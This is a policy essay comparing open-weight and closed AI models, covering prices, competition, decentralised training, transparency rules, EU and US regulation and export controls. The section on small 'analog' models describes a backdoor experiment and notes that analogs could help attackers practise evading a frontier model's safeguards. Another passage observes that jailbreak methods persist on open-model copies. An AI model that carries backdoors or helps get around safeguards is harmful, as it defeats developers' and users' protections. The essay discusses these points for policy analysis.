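The average price on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent between early January and late November 2026, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million tokens. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), OpenRouter attributes only 28 percent of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open models. It attributes another 33 percent to the reuse of stored input, which costs much less than new input, and 16 percent to input making up a larger share of all tokens. About half of the fall therefore came from changes in how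 people use models, which would have lowered the average even if no provider had cut its prices.

The evidence is better for competition among the companies that run open models. Sixteen of them offered DeepSeek-V3 in September 2025, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, presumably because Anthropic set it. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, with a correlation of −0.23 between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price. That correlation is weak, and may arise partly because small models are cheap to run and easy for many companies to host. Even so, competition among 16 companies selling the same model probably holds its price down.

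It's much less clear that open models made closed companies charge less. Prices within each family of models barely moved in the summer of 2025, even as open rivals caught up. Closed companies sell cheap small models, such as Google's Flash Lite series, and may have designed them partly to hold off open competition, but they also compete with one another. *The Price of Progress* does no more than "suspect" that competition explains a large fall in the price of a given level of quality. Better chips and more efficient software would also have reduced prices. Stronger evidence would be that closed models became cheaper soon after a comparable open model came out, while closed models without such a rival did not.

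### Who makes the leading open models?

凤凰网 reports that seven of the ten most-used developers of open models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and that they account for 83 percent of the open models' tokens. These developers compete hard with one another. Tunguz, a technology investor, traced how DeepSeek's early lead on the platform passed to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi, and then to newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent.

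Two Western companies also released open-weight models late in 2026. Mistral, based in Paris, released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo therefore competes in the cheap part of the market, where buyers already had a lot of choice.

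A closed developer can charge for each token, sell subscriptions and charge companies to customise its models, as *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* describes. A developer that publishes its weights gives up much of this revenue, so it needs another reason to pay for training.

Some companies profit from products and services that people use alongside models. Amazon rents out computers, so like Nvidia it gains when more people run models, whoever made them. A company with few customers may give its model away to get noticed. Chinese developers have another reason to give theirs away, because a foreign company that would not send confidential documents to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

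These reasons can stop applying. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and competition from other hosts leaves its developer a profit of 5 cents per million tokens. The developer would have to serve

$100 million / $0.05 = 2 billion million tokens,

or 2 quadrillion, to recover its costs. That is almost two-thirds of everything OpenRouter handled in a year, for all models together. With a closed model and a profit of $1 per million tokens, 100 trillion would be enough. A developer whose model becomes good enough to sell at the higher price has an obvious reason to stop publishing the weights. It may also worry about helping its rivals, since, as *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* found, too much openness early on can cost a developer its lead later.

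Companies have changed their minds both for and against releasing model weights. Mozilla noted that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the summer of 2026, and its ranking has a separate category for models whose developers have promised the weights but not released them. If a few companies stopped releasing new open models, the existing ones would soon fall behind.

### Training on a rival's answers

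On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It's a common technique and isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from building competing models this way.

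Sources disagree about how much Chinese companies have gained by using US AI models to train their own. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official called the practice the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July.

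If the American official is right, the leading open developers are less independent than they look. They can undercut American companies, but much of their progress depends on access to those companies' models, and they would struggle to overtake them through distillation. The American companies could widen their lead by blocking that access. If they block it and Chinese models keep up anyway, distillation probably didn't matter much.

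Distillation gives buyers cheaper models sooner, which is good for competition in the short run. But a company earns less from expensive research when rivals copy the results within months, so it may invest less or restrict what its customers can do. Anthropic's short-lived policy of giving worse answers to suspected competitors, which Konwinski criticised, shows how such restrictions could harm ordinary researchers.

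### Who owns the computers?

Vance-Law and Bligen interviewed 36 people for a report by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026 and found working alternatives to the largest AI companies at nearly every stage. The exceptions were making chips and training frontier models, which remain concentrated.

The world's AI chips are spread across many data centres. At the end of 2025 the largest each had the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 2 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Ownership is much more concentrated than location. Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital investment in 2026.

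Chinese developers have much less computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies nevertheless make most of the leading open models, which suggests that a developer can stay within a few months of the leaders without the biggest data centre. It still needs a great deal of money, and Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are themselves very large companies.

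Even the most open projects depend on someone with a lot of chips. Marin, an academic project, publishes its code, experiments and training records as it goes, which is far more than the weights. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, and it could train this model only because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters at a time and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation as

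6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations,

about a fortieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

### Training on many owners' machines

Pooling scattered computers could in theory remove the need for a rich company or a generous donor, but communication between them is slow. When many chips train a model together, each works on different data, and they regularly combine their results into one set of parameters. This is quick inside a data centre. Over typical home connections, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. Training such a model requires about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

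The solution is to exchange less data, less often. The largest model trained in this way so far appears to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then worked out how far each parameter had moved and sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its size and 12 bits to show which parameter it belonged to. Sending every change at the usual 32 bits would have taken

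(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

times as much data. Since participants shared their results only once every 30 steps, the total saving was about 4,400 times. They kept a record of most of what they hadn't sent and added it to the next round, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through.

Anyone could join, so the project also had to deal with cheats. A program tested samples of the contributions to see whether they improved the model. It also checked whether each one helped more with the participant's assigned text than with other text, because work copied from another participant would fail this test. Useful contributors earned rewards through a blockchain.

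Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge and lower on some tests of common sense. That is impressive for a model trained by strangers over the internet, but Llama 2 was nearly three years old by then. The project also expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres, so the participants weren't hobbyists.

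In July 2026 the company Pluralis Research reported in *Agora* that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, had trained a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. Each machine held only one part of the model and passed its results to the next, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about an eighteenth of the computation used for Covenant-72B.

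This design also means no participant ever has the complete weights. Pluralis wants contributors to own such models collectively, which would let them earn money from their work. This differs from open weights, because a model that anyone can download for free brings its owners little income.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest ordinary ones. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

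Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training networks can grow fast enough for long enough to reach the frontier this decade, because they need people to supply the machines. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research, had enough power at its peak to train a model with about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 operations. These comparisons suggest that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they are now. Coordinating many separate machines also wastes some of their work. A simple extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

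Bitcoin grew so large because it pays the people who run its machines. A training network would need a similar source of income to grow as much, and would have to earn that income while competing with companies that already give away better models.

### How much more competitive is the market?

Firms that build on models have probably gained the most. They can choose among many good, cheap models, move an open model to another host if theirs raises prices, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models had disappeared in 2025, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.2 billion more for closed models at least as good. This is at most 3.5 percent of the market, partly because cheap closed models were also available. The estimate leaves out any price increases by closed companies that no longer faced open competitors, and the value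 of being able to modify a model. Because open models take a quarter of spending on OpenRouter, a similar estimate for 2026 would probably be much higher.

It is harder to tell whether this has led to more new firms or lower prices for their customers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, but acknowledges that research on open models' economic effects is limited. Closed models were improving and becoming more popular at the same time, so the number of projects might have grown quickly anyway.

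Among model makers, open releases have brought in serious new competitors, most of them Chinese, and closed companies have lost a substantial share of spending on at least one platform. Agents came to account for most use at the same time, so better open models may not be the only cause. There is little sign of the same pressure at the top of the market. Even customers who could switch to an open model in minutes still spend most of their money with closed companies, and only a few very rich companies can train a better model than theirs.

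## Can the two strategies be pursued together?

Governments cannot get transparency simply by encouraging open models, because releasing a model's weights does not tell the public how its developer tested it. Some companies release weights or disclose their testing, but not both.

### Open weights don't make an open company

Five of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index let anyone download their flagship model. On the scores that Wan and colleagues report, these open developers averaged about 50 out of 100 and the eight closed ones about 35. Without IBM in the open group and Writer in the closed group, the averages fall to about 39 and 30.

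Part of the open developers' lead is almost automatic, because anyone who downloads a model can find out most of the basic facts about it, such as its size and architecture. All five open developers earned at least 75 percent of the points for disclosing these facts, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. The best-known open developers do much worse on subjects that the weights don't reveal. Alibaba earned no points for disclosing risks, and DeepSeek and Meta earned 20 percent, compared with 60 percent for Anthropic and OpenAI. IBM, another open developer, earned all of them, which shows that a company can release its weights and also publish its risk tests.

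Meta scored 60 on the Index in 2024 and IBM scored 64. In 2025 both had open flagship models and both wrote their own reports for the Index, but Meta fell to 31 and IBM rose to 95. Mistral fell even further than Meta, from 55 to 18, and scored zero on disclosure of what went into its model. Its result is harder to interpret because the Index classed its 2025 flagship as closed and Mistral didn't submit a report.

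Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. They studied only 13 companies, so even the correlation could easily depend on which ones they chose. A government that wants to know how an open developer tested its model will have to ask the developer for that information.

### Duties that end at release

Open developers can meet most of SB 53's disclosure duties as easily as closed ones, because most of those duties apply before or at release, when the developer still has full control of the model. It can test the model, publish a safety framework, report on internal use and protect the weights until it releases them. The two strategies conflict mainly over duties that continue after release.

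artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, continuous monitoring and phased access among the EU code's safeguards for the riskiest models. An open developer can't apply these to copies that other people run. However, the code ends the duty to protect a model from theft once the developer has released it publicly. By late 2025, IBM was the only one of the Index's five open developers to have signed the code, though the others may have had other reasons for not signing.

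Withdrawing an open model is harder still. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to request that a developer recall a model from the market (European Commission, 2025). The developer of an open model could take down its own download page, and hosting companies might do the same, but copies would remain on other people's computers. Releasing a corrected version would not change those copies either.

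Critics of SB 1047 worried about who should answer for a stranger's modifications, and the guidelines handle this problem better. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risks. This is fair to open developers, but removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. The person who did it would normally have no duties under these rules, and the original developer couldn't stop them.

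### Developers out of reach

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product there takes on the developer's duties instead. Regulators can therefore hold a company responsible when a European bank buys a chatbot, but not when a criminal downloads the model.

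Regulators also need enough staff to pursue developers who ignore them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, and neither of the two Chinese companies in the Index had signed the code of practice.

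When many people train a model together, the Commission would usually treat the project's coordinator as the developer. This approach should work for projects with a recognisable organiser, but it would be much harder to apply to a network that nobody runs.

### Disclosures that help attackers

If a researcher publishes a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can often block it. The same method will work on existing copies of an open model for as long as people keep them. Developers that filter dangerous texts out of their training data face a similar problem, because attackers could use an exact list of the removed texts to work out what to put back.

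Like Bommasani and colleagues, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that companies send sensitive details confidentially to the government instead of publishing them. For an open model, the government needs this report before release, while it can still ask the developer to wait. After release, officials can do little except warn the people the model might harm.

### The EU's open-source exemption

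The EU already exempts developers of open models from some requirements if their models fall below the limit for systemic risk. These developers don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators, prepare documentation for companies that build on their models or, if they are based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. Releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how its developer complied with copyright law, according to the guidelines.

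The conditions are strict. The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model, so one that forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to get special permission doesn't qualify. The licence can still include narrow restrictions to protect public safety. The developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional support.

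The exemption ends at the limit for systemic risk, which is about four times the computation planned for Marin's largest model. The Commission can also designate a model below that limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. This is a useful safeguard against dangerous models that are cheap to train, provided officials find out about them before release.

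The exemption rests partly on the idea that a model with public weights, architecture and instructions is already highly transparent. The Index is strong evidence against this. The documentation that open developers may skip includes how they tested the model and what they found. A better exemption would still require a short summary of the safety tests, which would take very little work for a small developer that had run few of them.

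### Duties only for the largest companies

Another way to protect small developers is to exempt them whether or not they release their weights. SB 53 largely does this. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much stronger federal version in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The proposal would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would have to meet minimum safety standards, and government examiners would check that they did.

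These companies would also report confidentially every three months on how far they had automated their own research, including how much computation they used for autonomous work and what share of the results a human checked. They would have four business days to report any major change. The public would get summaries of the parts about safety and oversight. ARI would never penalise a company merely for a truthful disclosure, which should make companies less reluctant to look for problems.

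The plan doesn't apply to academics or most startups, even if they build on a covered company's open model. But the next dangerous open model may come from a company the law doesn't cover. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of SB 1047's passage, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on its base model's final training run. That figure excludes earlier research, but it is still far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

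ARI proposes that a regulator regularly update the computation threshold and eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. This would cover capable models that are cheap to train, but it would also bring small companies under rules written for large ones. Lawmakers can't fully avoid choosing between covering these models and exempting small companies, because a small developer's release of an open model is as irreversible as a large developer's.

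ARI also wants the government to be able to halt a release or recall a model in an emergency. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. For an open model, an order would do little good after publication.

### Small models for researchers

In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise between open and closed models. A company would have to publish the weights of a smaller "analog" of each frontier model within one to three months of releasing that model. The analog would have a similar design but only 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, and the company would train it on the same data and on the large model's outputs. Researchers could then study how the company trains its models without getting the large one.

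An analog with 8 billion parameters would cost an estimated $93,000, or 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. An analog of this size is appropriate for a frontier model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

The proposal depends on whether discoveries about a small model also apply to a large one. In one experiment, researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. They then found a pattern that suppressed the backdoor when added to the model's internal activity. They translated the pattern for two larger models with the same kind of backdoor, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent. Another team transferred patterns from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

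These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The paper's four authors all work at the same company, Martian, and one of them also led the backdoor experiment, so independent tests on much larger models would be valuable.

A small model also lacks the abilities that make frontier models most dangerous. Nobody could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face by studying an analog that wasn't capable of it. Analogs seem better suited to studying flaws that come from the training data, such as hidden biases or backdoors.

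The strongest objection is that if fixes transfer from small models to large ones, attacks may too. A hacker could use the small analog to practise getting around the large model's safeguards, with no risk that the company would notice. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release to rule this out, but a company can't test for every attack that people might later invent.

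The benefit to competition would probably be modest, because startups can already choose among many good small models. But academics would gain a rare chance to see how the leading companies train theirs.

### Public research institutions

*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by the academics Asawa and Gonzalez, rejects the choice between trusting a few companies and releasing everything. It calls for permanently funded nonprofit institutions that work at the frontier of AI, train researchers and advise policymakers. Like Konwinski's research commons, these would rely on money from governments, companies and philanthropists. They might let trusted researchers study their models' internal workings in a secure setting instead of publishing the weights.

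Asawa and Gonzalez think outside evaluators can't currently do this job, because the companies decide who gets access, what they may study and how much they can publish. The restrictions on METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI support this criticism. Independent experts with frontier experience would also make disclosure more useful, since regulators need someone who can tell whether the technical reports they receive make sense.

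The proposal's main weakness is its funding. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some frontier labs began with similar ideals and changed because research became so expensive. They think permanent public and philanthropic support would prevent a repeat, now that AI's economic importance is clear. But Marin depended on donated computing power for a model far below the frontier, and an institution that needs billions of dollars every year has to keep its funders happy. If AI companies are among them, its advice on regulating those companies will be less independent than it looks.

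An institution that decides who counts as a trusted researcher also isn't offering innovation without permission.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's strategy is to avoid heavy regulation now while preparing governments to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this will take, and that competent oversight takes years to build. They therefore want governments to collect information, protect whistleblowers, test models and hire experts. The strategy is "radical" in how much they think governments should spend on it, which is almost without limit because the money would be trivial compared with what is at stake.

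Transparency requirements fit well with decentralised innovation because most of their cost falls on taxpayers. One essay describes a reporting rule, proposed under President Biden, that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. Collecting the information takes more work than sending the email, but these companies already collect much of it.

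Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions, because laws are hard to change. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But the wish to keep options open is a reason to be wary of open models, because it is easier to repeal a law than to get back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Winter and Bullock recommend helping companies protect their weights from theft, so that a company that discovers a dangerous ability can delay release, an option that open developers voluntarily give up.

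The essay's most serious objection to its own strategy is that a government might abuse its added capacity. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposal and prefer measures such as testing, which are harder to turn against citizens. This is a good but incomplete answer, because a government can still use information collected for one purpose to decide how to use the powers it already has.

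### Export controls on weights

One of those powers is control over exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. Each better open model would therefore have exempted more closed models. This was logical, because restricting exports of a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a more powerful open one.

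*The Open Weight Paradox* reports that the department thought the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks at the time. It adds that the First Amendment would have made a ban on publication hard to defend, since American courts have treated computer code as speech. The courts are less certain to treat weights the same way, because weights are billions of numbers that no human can read. The department began to rescind the rule in May 2025.

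A year later the Commerce Department used export controls much more abruptly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). By the end of the month the department had authorised the models' release to specific trusted partners.

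The order shows that a government can stop a closed model almost overnight, and that doing so can badly hurt customers who depend on one company. This is a strong practical argument for having open alternatives. A similar order against an open model would work only before the model is published. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points.

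As long as comparable Chinese models are available, export controls, like an American ban on open weights, would do little except move customers to those models. The controls make more sense for a model well ahead of anything people can download.

None of these designs has been in use long enough for anyone to measure its effect on accidents or competition, so the table describes likely effects and how good the evidence for them is.

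| Design | What it asks of whom | Safety | Competition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU open-source exemption | Open developers below the systemic-risk limit keep a copyright policy and summarise their training data; those above it have the full duties | Little information about tests of exempt models; stronger checks on the riskiest | Saves small open developers paperwork | Weak; the Index contradicts the idea that open models are already transparent |
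| Duties only for the largest companies | The biggest developers disclose their safety practices and, under ARI's plan, meet minimum standards | Covers most frontier models but may miss cheap or foreign ones | Protects startups and academics | Moderate on low costs for small companies; weak on safety |
| Analog models | Frontier developers publish a small version of each new model | Helps researchers study training flaws, but may help attackers too | Modest help for academics and startups | Promising experiments, but only on small models |
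| Public research institutions | Governments, companies and donors pay; companies share knowledge and access | Gives regulators independent expertise | Spreads frontier skills, if funding lasts | Mostly argument |
| Radical optionality | Companies report to the government, which hires experts and tests models | Prepares governments to act, but prevents little by itself | Very small burden on developers | Plausible on cost; untested on safety |
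| Export controls on weights | Developers get a licence before giving foreigners a model or access to it | Can delay the spread of a closed model; can't recall an open one | Can cut off customers suddenly and help foreign rivals | One order against one company, with no measured safety benefit |
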